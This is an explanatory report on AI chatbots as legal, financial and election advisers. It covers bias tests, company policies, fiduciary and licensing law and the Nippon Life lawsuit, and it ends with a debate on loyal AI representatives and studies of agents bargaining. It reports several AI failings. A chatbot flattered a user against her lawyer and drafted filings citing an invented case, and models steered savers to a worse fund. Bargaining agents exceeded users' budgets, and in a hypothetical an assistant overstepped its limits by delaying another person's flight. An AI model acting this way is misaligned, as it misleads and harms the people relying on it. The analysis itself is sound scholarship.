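A chatbot can give the main options and the case against each, which makes slant easier to see and leaves the choice to the user. The Colorado draft argues that a legal tool built to get the best outcome might steer people towards settling when they would rather fight. Suppose the Glasgow tenant has a 60% chance of winning her £900, and her landlord offers £600. Fighting is worth £540 on average, so a tool that maximises money would tell her to settle. If the tool instead shows her that she can take a certain £600, or fight with a 60% chance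 of £900 and a 40% chance of nothing, she can decide how much a ruling against her landlord is worth to her.

The system still decides which options to list and how to describe them. A Marketplace reporter found Claude's account of a California campaign finance measure mostly useful. But Claude summed up the measure as giving candidates more funding choices, and the reporter thought it was really about the influence of big money. The reporter's view is also an opinion, though voters might judge the measure quite differently depending on which description they read.

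David Rand, who worked on the large persuasion experiments, told Marketplace that voters should put the same question to several models and ask them to explain any differences. This should work better against slant than against outdated facts, because Grok and OpenAI's model differ sharply in slant, while several models often share the same outdated facts. Rand also gives his chatbots a standing instruction to tell him what is true, not what he wants to hear. He says this changes their answers. A company could make that instruction the default.

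### Pausing before a step that can't be undone

Before an agent pays, files or sends something, it can show the user what it is about to do and wait for approval. ChatGPT Wallet does this for purchases. An agent that files court papers could show the court, the deadline and any claims the user would give up. Pausing for approval limits the damage from all four faults, provided the mistake is visible on the screen.

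Asking for approval too often could make it useless as a protection. Someone who approves 30 sensible purchases a month will have approved hundreds before the first bad one, and may no longer be reading the requests by then. It therefore makes sense for the adviser to pause only before steps that are large, unusual or hard to reverse.

The right length of a pause also varies. If $10,000 would earn 5% a year, delaying the investment by a day costs about $1.40 on average, which is little to give up for a chance to reconsider. But a tenant whose filing is due today could lose her whole claim by waiting a day.

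### What the companies promise

OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed policies for the 2026 elections. Google's election statement covers all of its products and deals with AI more briefly.

| Company | Neutrality | Persuasion and campaigning | Voting information |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Objective by default, without hiding relevant viewpoints | No manipulation targeted at particular people or groups, no mass-produced campaign messages, no political ads | Democracy Works data and official links |
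| Anthropic | Equal depth and rigour for different viewpoints | No deceptive campaigns or misleading claims about voting | Banner linking to TurboVote |
| Google | Not discussed | Rules against deception in search and advertising | Links to official sites |

Bernard found less evidence of safeguards at the other companies. Meta's election statement describes no safeguards for Meta AI's answers, and Microsoft does not appear to have updated its commitments from the previous election cycle. xAI has no clear election policy, and its chatbot Grok readily endorses candidates.

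OpenAI's rule on manipulation restricts only part of what makes chatbots persuasive. ChatGPT may write a speech supporting a candidate for a general audience, but not a letter that plays on a particular neighbour's insecurities. In the British persuasion experiments, filling arguments with facts made them much more persuasive, while tailoring them to the listener made little difference. OpenAI's ban on mass-produced campaign messages restricts some of this fact-based persuasion, if OpenAI can detect the messages.

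Both companies also promise to respect users' autonomy. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes models that help people make their own best decisions and don't steer them with an agenda. But it also says developers and users can override most of the guidelines, so a promise about ChatGPT may not hold for another company's app built on the same model. In the fund experiment, GPT-5 mini promoted the worse fund because the researchers had instructed it to.

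Anthropic's constitution for Claude, as quoted in learntechmaury's *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution*, says that Claude should generally avoid "unsolicited political opinions", as most professionals who deal with the public do. The rule does not cover opinions that users ask for, so it may allow Claude to recommend a candidate to users who have shared their views, as Claude sometimes did in the Yale study.

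### Whether the models comply

The companies' own tests show better results than most independent ones, partly because they measure different things. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports even-handedness scores of 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 95% for Claude Opus 4.7. A model scores badly if, for example, it defends one position at length and gives the opposing one a single sentence. Anthropic has published the method and the questions, so others can repeat the test.

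Anthropic also reports that Sonnet 4.6 searched the web for 95% of questions about the midterms. But frequent searching doesn't guarantee correct answers. In the test by de la Fuente and colleagues, which used harder questions and the API, only 64% of the same model's English answers were accurate and complete.

Digital Trends describes a Washington Post test in which OpenAI's model gave one-sided, left-leaning answers to political questions 80% of the time, while Gemini gave arguments from both sides in more than 90% of its answers. The Post looked only at short answers, which leave less room for a second side, but Gemini's usually included one. OpenAI's result is hard to reconcile with its promise of objectivity, even if longer conversations are more balanced.

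Researchers at the University of Copenhagen created fictitious voters from Danish candidates' answers to a newspaper's candidate test, then asked chatbots which party each voter should support. The chatbots recommended the Red–Green Alliance, the Moderates and Liberal Alliance disproportionately often. Some models never put the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats first. A chatbot that treats parties equally in essays about policy can evidently still favour some of them when it matches voters to parties.

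Models do best at rejecting false claims. In English, none of the six models that de la Fuente and colleagues tested affirmed misleading claims about elections more than 4% of the time. Anthropic's tests suggest that models handle misuse less well in longer conversations. Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately to 99.8% of 600 single requests, half of them harmful, but in 90% of simulated conversations where someone tried step by step to run an influence campaign.

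Whether chatbots respect autonomy is much harder to test. The closest measurement, the study of 1.5 million Claude conversations, was partly Anthropic's own work.

### Tools from courts and governments

A court can build an assistant that covers only its own procedures, which makes it easier to check than a general chatbot. Alaska's court system expected to build one in three months. Butler (2026), in *When courts meet GenAI*, reports that it took more than a year, because errors can damage someone's legal position and the team kept testing and refining the assistant. It still carries a caution. Butler gives no error rate, so other courts can't tell how much the extra time improved accuracy.

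Butler considers purpose-built tools safer than general ones. This is plausible, but she writes for Thomson Reuters, which sells legal AI, and access to a legal database doesn't prevent all errors. In 2024, researchers at Stanford and Yale tested AI research tools that LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters make for lawyers, and found that they gave false or unsupported answers between 17% and 33% of the time. The tools have changed since then, but a tenant would be less able than a lawyer to catch their errors.

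A government chatbot can also get the law wrong. In 2024 the news organisation The Markup found that New York City's chatbot for businesses wrongly said that employers could take a share of their workers' tips and that landlords could refuse tenants with housing vouchers. People may be especially likely to trust such answers because they come from the government that enforces the rules.

Alaska's courts also tried to sort uses of AI into red, amber and green for people without lawyers. They gave up because the same use can be safe in one case and risky in another. Instead they prepared guidance for clerks, librarians and self-help staff on how to discuss AI-written drafts without endorsing any tool. Staff remain available to spot a missing step, but they can help only people who come to the counter before the deadline.

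The Colorado draft is unusually specific about who should be responsible for a tool's mistakes. It calls for a named lawyer or legal oversight officer with the authority to stop a faulty feature, independent audits before major updates, and a permanent log of the tool's answers to each user. A tenant who missed a deadline could use the log to prove that the tool gave her the wrong date. But the draft also says developers should not keep identifiable legal information after a session without the user's consent. The tenant's landlord might also try to obtain the log. Before courts start keeping these records, they would have to decide who can see them.

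## Legal duties that could bind AI advisers

If a solicitor had given the Glasgow tenant the English time limit, she could probably sue the solicitor over the £2,700 claim she lost. She would have a much weaker case against a chatbot's maker, because the law doesn't clearly treat a chatbot's user as a client. Makers also write terms that limit how far users may rely on the answers. OpenAI cited its terms in its defence to an Illinois lawsuit, RTÉ reports.

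Lawyers and investment advisers owe their clients a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. The duty of care requires reasonable skill and effort, so a housing lawyer has to find out which country a flat is in before quoting a deadline. A mistake that any careful lawyer might make is not a breach. The duty of loyalty requires advisers to put the client's interests first. An adviser who recommends a fund with a 1% fee to earn a hidden commission breaches this duty, even if every statement about the fund is true. Finance professors who compared seven chatbots' advice warned that these tools owe users no such duty, according to Quartz.

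### What loyalty would require of an AI

In *AI loyalty* (2020), Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues call an AI system loyal to the degree that its design minimises conflicts of interest, reveals those that remain and puts users' interests first. They would start by removing any arrangement in which a recommendation earns money for the system's maker or funder, and would have the system prominently disclose any remaining conflict. Users or auditors should be able to see the system's goals, and ideally users could adjust them, for example by ranking privacy above price.

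Aguirre and colleagues don't think disclosure alone is enough. Companies tend to bury it in terms nobody reads, or repeat it so often that people ignore it. The experiment with two index funds, in which disclosure made no detectable difference, supports their view.

They would rather change how the company earns money, so that revenue depends on whether people use the assistant rather than on what it recommends. A subscription brings in the same amount whichever fund a saver buys. But it also rewards answers that keep people subscribed, and users of Claude gave above-average ratings to conversations that could disempower them. Aguirre and colleagues add that loyal assistants might go mainly to people who can pay for them.

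A law requiring loyalty would have to define a user's "best interest", which is hard when a person wants incompatible things. Aguirre and colleagues suggest separating such cases from plain disloyalty, such as recommending a worse option that earns the AI's maker a kickback. A court could rule on the kickback without deciding how much of a young worker's savings should be in stocks.

Loyalty to the user must also have limits. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines an assistant whose user has booked an anniversary dinner and a dinner with the UN secretary-general for the same evening. The assistant resolves the conflict by delaying the secretary-general's plane. Aguirre and colleagues reply that a loyal assistant should give other people the weight its user would give them, but never less than a fixed minimum.

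### Information fiduciaries and shareholders

The law professor Jack Balkin (2015), in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment*, proposed fiduciary duties for technology companies as a way to protect digital privacy without violating free speech. An information fiduciary is a person or business that has special duties regarding the information it obtains through its relationship with someone. Balkin (2020), in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy*, based these duties on people's dependence on companies and vulnerability to them, because companies use personal data to predict and control what people do. The argument seems to fit chatbots even better than the social networks he had in mind, since people tell a chatbot about their debts in order to get advice.

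Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, object that fiduciary duties to users would clash with the duties directors owe to shareholders. Suppose a chatbot company could earn $50 million a year by steering savers into sponsored funds that cost them $200 million. A duty of loyalty to users would forbid this, even though shareholders would want the $50 million. Piety, in *Radical Skepticism About Information Fiduciaries*, agrees that the conflict is fundamental, because these companies sell users' attention. Khan and Pozen also fear that calling the companies fiduciaries would make lawmakers complacent about the companies' size and business models.

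*A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021) defends the model against this critique. One answer is that directors may pursue profit only by lawful means, so if a statute banned the steering, shareholders could not demand it, just as they cannot demand tax fraud. Listed brokerages such as Charles Schwab already run advisory businesses that owe duties to clients. But those clients pay fees, while free chatbot users may bring in money only through advertisers. A statute can settle which duty comes first, but it can't make a business profitable if its revenue depends on disloyalty to users.

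Courts are unlikely to create the duty on their own. LPE Project's *Privacy Legislation Not Common Law Duties* noted that no court had yet identified an information fiduciary, and described the idea as useful as a model for legislation. *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022) works on developing such a model and acknowledges that many people doubt that anyone can say what such a duty would require.

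### Bans on practising law without a licence

American states already restrict who may give legal advice. People may represent themselves, but a friend without a licence can't act as their lawyer. Pathak explains in *AI, Unauthorized Practice of Law, and the Architecture of Access to Justice* that courts allow anyone to publish general legal information but treat applying the law to a particular person's facts as legal practice. Even telling someone which form to fill in can count as legal practice.

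The case for these bans is that clients can't judge legal advice and may not be able to undo its effects. Someone who signs away a claim on bad advice has usually lost it for good. In 1841, an Illinois court gave a similar reason for refusing a document signed by an unlicensed agent. According to *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026), the court wanted to protect litigants from the ignorance of "pretenders".

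The bans also protect lawyers from competition. Kalish notes that in the mid-1800s New Hampshire let any citizen over 21 practise law and Indiana let any voter do so. Late in the century, corporations began to do legal work without lawyers, and in 1917 Illinois banned corporations from providing legal services. The timing fits the view that lawyers were protecting their incomes, though companies selling legal services could also have created new risks for the public.

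A ban on unlicensed legal advice does little for people who can't get a lawyer anyway. Pathak cites estimates that federally funded legal aid groups can't adequately help with 71% of the civil problems people bring them, and that there are 2.8 paid legal aid lawyers for every 10,000 Americans in poverty. England and Wales have no general ban, so anyone there may give legal advice, and the law reserves only certain activities, such as conducting litigation, for authorised people.

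Pathak proposes that chatbots explain the law in plain language and write up what users have decided to file, without applying the law to the facts of their cases. But this rule would have barred ChatGPT from looking for the judge's errors in one of her own examples. Lynn White, a tenant in a California trailer park, had lost a jury trial that exposed her to more than $55,000 in back rent and penalties, and could no longer keep her lawyer. ChatGPT identified procedural errors in the judge's rulings and drafted her filings, and she got the eviction overturned.

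### DoNotPay and Nippon Life

Consumer law is narrower and punishes false claims about a product instead of the advice itself. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called the world's first robot lawyer. In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer regulator, charged that the company had never tested whether its product worked as well as a human lawyer. In January 2025 the FTC finalised an order requiring DoNotPay to pay $193,000, notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and stop comparing its service to a real lawyer without evidence. The order doesn't stop DoNotPay from giving legal help, and it wouldn't restrain a company that gives the same help while disclaiming any comparison with lawyers.

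*Nippon Life v. OpenAI* tests whether AI advice can itself be unlawful. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim against the insurer Nippon Life in January 2024 and signed away any further claims. National Law Review's *The Case Was Settled, But ChatGPT Thought Otherwise* (2026) summarises what the insurer alleges happened next. When her lawyer told her a year later that she couldn't reopen the case, she uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether she was being gaslighted. ChatGPT agreed that the lawyer had "invalidated" her feelings. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to draft at least 44 filings, one of which cited an invented case.

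Nippon Life sued OpenAI in March 2026, accusing it of practising law without a licence, interfering with the settlement and helping Dela Torre abuse the courts. Pathak puts the insurer's defence costs at $300,000. The Japan News' *Nippon Life Insurance's U.S. Arm Sues OpenAI Over Legal Assistance* (2026) reports that the insurer wants $10.3 million and an end to ChatGPT's legal services.

OpenAI answers that ChatGPT is a tool and not a "person", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dismissal Motion Says ChatGPT Is Mere Tool, Not Attorney* (2026). It argues that software which predicts words can't have the knowledge or intent that the other two claims require. Nippon Life replies that the defendant is OpenAI, which trained the model and is responsible for its product. It also cites OpenAI's own report on a security incident, which described AI agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal. Kalish thinks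 OpenAI is trying to have it both ways by praising ChatGPT's help to people without lawyers while denying that it can give legal advice. The two positions are compatible if a tool can be useful without having intentions, but that wouldn't settle whether the company selling it provides a legal service.

Nippon Life's case against OpenAI was still pending in October 2026, and the ruling may be narrower than the publicity suggests. Kalish points out that Nippon Life relied on an Illinois law written for unlicensed individuals rather than the 1917 ban on corporations practicing law, although the ban looks like a better fit. If OpenAI wins because ChatGPT isn't a person, the 1917 ban would remain untested.

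Licensing laws exist mainly to protect users like Dela Torre, but the plaintiff in her case is her opponent. A newer case comes from the user's side. Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* that the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI in October 2026 over her death. They allege that ChatGPT in effect practised medicine without a licence when it designed a schedule for reducing her medication.

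### State bills on professional advice

Gluck and Fryc (2026), in *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, count 98 chatbot bills in 34 states. Most of the restrictions on professional services in the enacted laws concern health, and Colorado's is the only one they mark as going beyond health. From January 2027, Colorado will bar companies from presenting an AI service as a licensed legal, health or dietary professional (Colorado Legislative Council Staff, *HB 26-1263*, 2026). This restriction does not cover the advice that chatbots give.

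The original, broader version of New York's best-known chatbot bill would have let people sue over chatbot output that amounted to professional advice, according to Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*. A critic in Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) objected that courts would have to guess where lawful information ended and unlicensed practice began. An AI committee of the New York State Bar Association supported the bill. Lawyers have seen bad advice harm clients, but they also have an interest in keeping out a free competitor.

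As amended, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) covers only chatbots that impersonate a licensed professional. Telling users that they are talking to a machine would not excuse the company, but it would be excused if a user deliberately evaded its safeguards. The attorney general could seek up to $15,000 a day. The amended text no longer gives users a right to sue, although *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots* (Gonzalez, 2026) shows that the bill's sponsor had argued that people should be able to seek damages. A chatbot that says it isn't a lawyer and then gives a tenant a wrong deadline would probably not break this law. LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) shows that the bill went back to the Senate's Rules Committee in June 2026 and has not moved since.

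### When advice about money becomes regulated

Financial law depends less on who is speaking than on how specific the advice is.

| Place | Advice that generally requires registration or authorisation | Usually outside the rules |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Advice about securities, given as a business and for compensation | Impersonal advice, such as a newsletter's; advice on debts or budgets |
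| United Kingdom | Advice, given as a business, on the merits of buying or selling a particular investment | General information, such as how index funds work |
| European Union | A recommendation of a particular investment, presented as suitable for the person or based on their circumstances | General advice; recommendations made only to the public at large |

Suppose the man who inherited $8,000 asks a chatbot what to do with it. If the chatbot tells him to pay off his credit card, no securities law applies, though this is the most valuable advice he could get. If it looks at his linked bank account and names a fund for him, its advice comes close to the kind regulated in all three places. A registered adviser giving the same advice would have to consider his circumstances and act in his interest. It is unsettled whether a general chatbot that does this should count as an adviser, particularly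 in the United States, where it is also unclear what counts as compensation when the service is free.

Regulators have so far mostly warned users. In March 2025 the European Securities and Markets Authority cautioned investors against relying on public AI tools. In November 2025 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority pointed out that people who get advice from general-purpose AI tools cannot use the financial ombudsman or the compensation scheme for that advice. In April 2026 Britain began to let authorised firms offer "targeted support", suggestions designed for groups of similar customers. This could give people with small savings a cheap alternative that comes with protection.

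A regulated firm still has its legal duties when it uses AI, so the law restricts a bank's chatbot more than it restricts ChatGPT. A rule proposed in the United States in 2023 would have gone further by requiring brokers and investment advisers to eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest in the predictive technology they use with investors, but the Securities and Exchange Commission withdrew it in June 2025. The rule would not have covered a general chatbot whose maker isn't a broker or adviser.

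### Elections in Europe and the United States

Under the EU's AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is intended to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep records, allow human oversight and meet standards of accuracy. The category excludes tools whose output voters never see, such as software that schedules a campaign's volunteers.

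A general chatbot will usually fall outside this category, because "intended" refers to the purpose its maker states in instructions and marketing. ChatGPT often recommended candidates in the Yale study, but OpenAI doesn't offer it for that purpose. A party that turned the same model into a canvassing chatbot would take on the maker's duties. Voting advice applications are harder to classify because their makers intend to inform voters but also expect the information to affect votes.

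These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but that year EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. The EU has banned purposefully manipulative AI that causes significant harm since February 2025. Since August 2026, makers have also had to ensure that people know when they are talking to an AI. Neither rule requires a chatbot to treat candidates evenly.

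An American law that did require this would have to satisfy the First Amendment, which protects political speech especially strongly. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI-made election content on free-speech grounds. Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's answers count as speech. In May 2025 another federal judge declined to decide that they do, in an early ruling in a case against the company Character.AI. States have more room to act against lies about how to vote, since the Supreme Court indicated in 2018 that they may ban messages intended to mislead voters about voting procedures. But such a ban wouldn't cover the wrong Michigan deadlines that Claude gave, because nobody intended them.

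### Whose adviser is it?

When a saver asks a bank's chatbot a question, the other parties involved may include the bank that runs the app, the company that built the model and a fund provider that pays for sales. Legal ethics offers one way to decide whom the chatbot should serve. An American lawyer may take payment from someone other than the client, such as an insurer paying for a driver's defence, but only if the client agrees and the payer doesn't interfere with the lawyer's judgment. Under that rule, the saver would be the chatbot's client even if someone else paid for the advice.

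It is less clear which company should be liable for a breach. The New York bill makes the operator of a chatbot liable and exempts developers that license their technology to others. That rule makes sense if the bank instructed the chatbot to favour a fund. But if the developer built in the preference during training, the bank might not know about it, and a saver who could sue only the bank would have no claim against the company responsible.

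Loyalty to a client also doesn't require agreeing with her. A loyal lawyer would have told Dela Torre that the settlement was final, as her own lawyer did. If Nippon Life's account is right, ChatGPT had already served her badly before the company incurred any costs.

### How a user could prove a breach

A breach of the duty of care can be fairly easy to show if the user has kept the conversation. The tenant could point to the wrong deadline and to the chatbot's failure to ask where she lived. A court would then ask what a careful adviser would have told her, so it wouldn't matter that she would never have heard of the £2,700 claim without the chatbot.

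Disloyalty, like slant, is easier to show with repeated tests. Suppose a bank's app recommended the worse of two funds to 70 of 100 test customers, even though its model could nearly always identify the better fund when asked directly, as GPT-5 mini could in the fund experiment. Chance couldn't plausibly explain that result, and a court could order the bank to produce its instructions to the model. A single saver would struggle to run such a test, and her loss in the first year may be too small to sue over. A regulator, or a group of savers in a class action, is better placed to bring the case.

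Eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI in October 2026, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. Many of the claims resemble earlier ones against Meta over its social media products, so they don't yet test whether chatbot makers have a duty to give good advice.

### Whether liability would drive help away

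Suppose 1,000 tenants who would otherwise do nothing ask a free chatbot about their deposits. It advises 900 of them well, and they recover £300 each. The other 100 follow bad advice and lose £500 each in costs. The tenants gain £270,000 and lose £50,000, so together they are £220,000 better off. But if the company earns £1 per user and has to pay for every loss, it takes in £1,000 and owes £50,000. It would have to charge £50 per user or stop answering, even though its advice does much more good than harm. Lawyers can carry this risk because their fees pay for insurance, but those fees are also part of why these tenants don't have a lawyer.

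Companies might instead change their terms and leave the product as it is. The Japan News reports that in October 2025 OpenAI prohibited using ChatGPT for tailored legal advice or for drafting court documents. Yet a later model, GPT-5.5 Pro, still answered Escher and colleagues' question about resigning. Users then get the same advice but have a weaker legal claim if it is wrong.

A company can comply with a ban on undisclosed kickbacks by not taking them, which costs it revenue but doesn't expose it to a claim for every honest mistake. A duty of care is more likely to make companies stop giving advice, especially in eviction and immigration cases, where errors do the most harm and many people have no lawyer. Lawmakers could make this less likely by holding companies liable only when they skip reasonable precautions, such as asking which country a flat is in before giving a deadline.

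## Whether a loyal personal AI would keep ordinary people's power intact

Even an AI adviser that met every duty of loyalty would face opponents with AI of their own, in court, in markets and in politics. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that such an adviser would still mostly protect ordinary people's power. He makes the case in *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)* (2025), a post he wrote in about an hour and a half. He doubts that all humans would lose their power as AI replaces their labour, but finds it quite plausible that a smaller group would end up with much of it.

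### Greenblatt's argument

The post doesn't list its premises, but the argument seems to need these:

1. People still have votes and wealth.
2. They would lose the power that these bring mainly by failing to notice threats or by investing worse than others do.
3. An AI representative that is aligned to one person, and competitive with the AI that others use, would supply the judgement that person lacks.

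If everyone got such a representative early enough, most of the problem would therefore be solved.

The point about investing relies on "strategy stealing", a term from game theory for copying a strategy that works for someone else. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Paul Christiano, 2019) applies the idea to AI. Suppose a hedge fund's AI works out which companies will gain most from automation, and the fund's money quadruples in ten years. A teacher with $20,000 and an equally good AI can buy the same shares and end up with $80,000. Strategy stealing preserves people's relative wealth without making them more equal, and it does nothing for someone with no savings. It also works only for strategies that people can use with any amount of money. The fund can buy a power station or hire lobbyists, but the teacher can't unless she pools her money with many other people.

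The representative would also watch for changes that take power away. Greenblatt mentions a company whose shareholders no longer control it well and a democracy whose voters will soon lose control of it. Suppose a company has 100 million shares with one vote each, and its managers propose to issue themselves 20 million new shares with ten votes each. The existing shareholders would go from holding all the votes to holding a third. Few small investors would find the proposal on page 70 of a dull document, but their representatives would read it and recommend voting against it. A representative could also warn voters that a technical-looking bill would let the government postpone elections.

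### Letting outsiders align the models

AI companies now decide whose interests their models serve. Greenblatt wants a law, or at least a norm, of "mandatory interoperability", which would require companies to give third parties enough access to retrain a model, not just write instructions for it. Outsiders would inspect this access, or the company would hand its model to secure third parties to run. Several firms could then sell versions of the same model and compete on how faithfully they serve users, as different web browsers are built on the same Chromium software. The AI company could earn roughly as much as before, so it would have less reason to resist than if it had to give the model away.

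The same access could let someone train away a model's refusal to help make a biological weapon. Greenblatt would therefore keep protections against that kind of misuse and restrict it more tightly than anything else. He also wants to stop companies from using their terms of service to control customers, or at least to make the rules for banning users transparent. Someone would still have to decide what counts as dangerous, and a company that could classify political organising as dangerous would regain much of its control.

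One commenter on the post doubts that retraining would achieve much, since companies already train models to be helpful and most useful personal information fits into a prompt. The commenter thinks AI companies' power comes from their profits and from having more advanced AI than the public, and that access to retraining changes neither. Another commenter replies that competition among retrained versions could push down prices. Greenblatt separately wants companies to release models more often, which would narrow the gap between the public's AI and their own. Retraining would probably matter most where a company has trained a model to have a preference, such as favoring the company's own products, that users can't remove with instructions.

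In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) call for similar representatives but would create them differently. They contrast "platform agents", which serve the companies that dominate search, shopping and communication, with "agent advocates", which act only for their users. A platform takes something from both buyer and seller, while an advocate is more like one side's lawyer. They expect platform agents to win by default, because platforms already have the users, the data and the money. To prevent this, they propose public access to capable models and computing power, open standards for agents, and market regulation that stops platforms from shutting advocates out.

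They favour models that anyone can download, because a company that only rents out access could later withdraw it. Greenblatt thinks that forcing companies to publish highly capable models would be hard to achieve and very dangerous. Downloadable models would protect users better if a company changed its mind, but nobody could add a safeguard to a copy already on someone's computer.

The two proposals also use "interoperability" differently. Greenblatt means that outsiders can change a company's model, while Kapoor and colleagues mean that a user's agent can work with other agents and services. The second kind is just as necessary when shops such as Amazon block outside agents. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue that people who are entitled to use a service should normally be able to use it through an agent, and that platforms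 should restrict agents only as needed to prevent concrete harm. American law may be moving the other way. Pattison and colleagues say that a preliminary injunction in Amazon's case against Perplexity points towards a rule that an agent needs the platform's permission as well as the user's.

Neither proposal ensures that representatives stay loyal. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has solved the technical problem of making an agent reliably loyal, and that a company that starts by building advocates may find it more profitable to turn them into platform agents.

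### Objections to the argument

Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, replied in June 2025 with *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*. He points out that states and companies will have stronger AI than individuals because they can spend more on it. He compares this with suing a large company today. The company can hire better lawyers, but its reasoning can't be much better than that of its best people, so a clever opponent can sometimes outsmart it. Someone with a cheap model would have less hope against a company running the best model at full power.

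His other objection would hold even if every AI were equally capable. A company can design its AI systems to share information and follow one plan, while the AIs representing many individuals have to serve people who want different things. Suppose a landlord charges 10,000 tenants an unlawful fee of $300 a year, and a lawsuit costs $50,000. No tenant would sue alone, although a joint lawsuit would cost them only $5 each. Their AIs could easily find one another, and Pattison and colleagues expect agents to help people find shared grievances and coordinate complaints. But some tenants would want repairs instead of money, some would fear losing their homes, and some would wait for others to pay. A law that let one tenant sue on behalf of all of them might help them more than giving each tenant a better AI.

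Kulveit concludes that people also need institutions that preserve their power, including something like a state that aims to empower its citizens. He still expects AI representatives to help somewhat, and *Gradual Disempowerment* recommended developing them.

A commenter on Greenblatt's post raised three more objections. First, as long as results depend on the user's skill, a corporate legal department will get more out of AI than a worker with little time to spare, and by the time skill no longer matters, the worker may already have lost most of his power. Second, the commenter expects powerful groups to capture any system that supplies everyone with a loyal AI. For example, a government could demand that every AI representative obey the law first, which sounds reasonable, and then rewrite the law. Third, a representative can't bargain for someone who has nothing that anyone else needs.

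| Objection | What is in doubt | Premise or feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| States and companies will have stronger AI | Whether ordinary people's representatives can be competitive | Feasibility |
| Companies coordinate better than individuals | Whether good individual judgement is enough | Premise |
| Some people have nothing to bargain with | Whether people still have power to use | Premise |
| Help comes too late | Whether people get representatives in time | Feasibility |
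| Powerful groups capture the system | Whether representatives stay loyal | Feasibility |

Greenblatt's claim is about what would happen if everyone had a competitive and loyal representative early enough. Even if all the objections about feasibility are right, they don't refute that claim, but they do make it much less useful.

The objection about bargaining applies most clearly to people with no savings whose work has lost its value. They would still have a vote equal to anyone else's, though it would matter less if elections lose influence as *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts.

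Coordination should be easier where an institution already combines people's decisions. The small shareholders in the earlier example don't have to find one another, because the company counts their votes. The tenants have no such procedure unless the law provides one.

In reply to the objection about capture, another commenter points out that the powerful are divided. American politicians need support from groups with different interests to change a law, so, on this argument, some groups would defend the system while others tried to corrupt it. This makes complete capture harder. But rivals can agree on a change that suits them all, as when two parties draw electoral districts that protect both parties' incumbents.

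*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that gradual disempowerment gives people time to understand the problem as it develops and use powerful AI to respond. This is a good answer if the early losses are visible and reversible, but a weaker one if the people who lose power first are those whose votes are needed to reverse the change.

### What happens when unequal agents bargain

Kulveit says it isn't clear that a weaker AI would lose when bargaining with a stronger one, and that anyone counting on AI representatives should want to know how AIs of unequal ability bargain. His group had to cut its experiments on this to almost nothing for lack of funding. In Project Deal, the stronger of two Claude models got better prices for its users. Other researchers have tested more models under more controlled conditions.

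Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models haggle over electronic devices, vehicles and property. When DeepSeek-R1 was the seller, buyers using weaker models paid about 2% more than a buyer using DeepSeek-R1. When DeepSeek-R1 was the buyer, sellers using weaker models got about 9.5% less than a seller using DeepSeek-R1. These are percentages of the price, so the percentage loss of profit can be much larger. If a car cost its seller $8,000 and would have sold for $10,000, a price 9.5% lower cuts the profit from $2,000 to $1,050.

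A weak agent therefore seems to hurt small sellers more than shoppers. The experiment didn't include labour, which is the most valuable thing many people sell. Some models also broke their instructions by exceeding the user's budget, which Qwen2.5-7B did 11.8% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 1.7%. Buyers' agents bargained less hard when they had larger budgets, so a wealthy user could overpay even with a good model.

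A stronger model doesn't always get the better deal. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between a supplier and a buyer who knew more than the supplier about likely demand. Among models from the same company, switching the stronger model from one side to the other shifted the division of the joint profit by about 17 percentage points. Among models from different companies, capability predicted the division poorly. Alibaba's top Qwen model, though highly capable, kept only 27% of the profit when it sold to other companies' models.

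Capability mattered more for avoiding losses. The weakest group of models accepted a deal that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle group in 0.6% and the strongest group in none. This is encouraging for ordinary users, because an AI representative may not have to match the best model to avoid deals that lose money, though it might still get a small share of the gains.

Instructions had an even larger effect on how the agents divided the profit. The level of patience each agent was told to show accounted for 90% of the variation that the experiment's design produced. Someone who urgently needs money could tell her agent to bargain as if she could wait, but if the talks dragged on, she would have to go without that money for longer, which is easier for a company with plenty of cash.

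Companies may also know more about their customers and have more alternatives, but the models in two other studies used such advantages badly. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told agents what the other side wanted. The agents understood this information but did not reliably get better deals, and the opening offers influenced the result more. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), models largely ignored which side had the better alternatives or more time, and conceded more when they were in the stronger position. This may protect customers for now, although a customer's agent that ignores leverage also wastes whatever leverage the customer has. The protection probably won't last, because companies would profit from models that use their advantages well.

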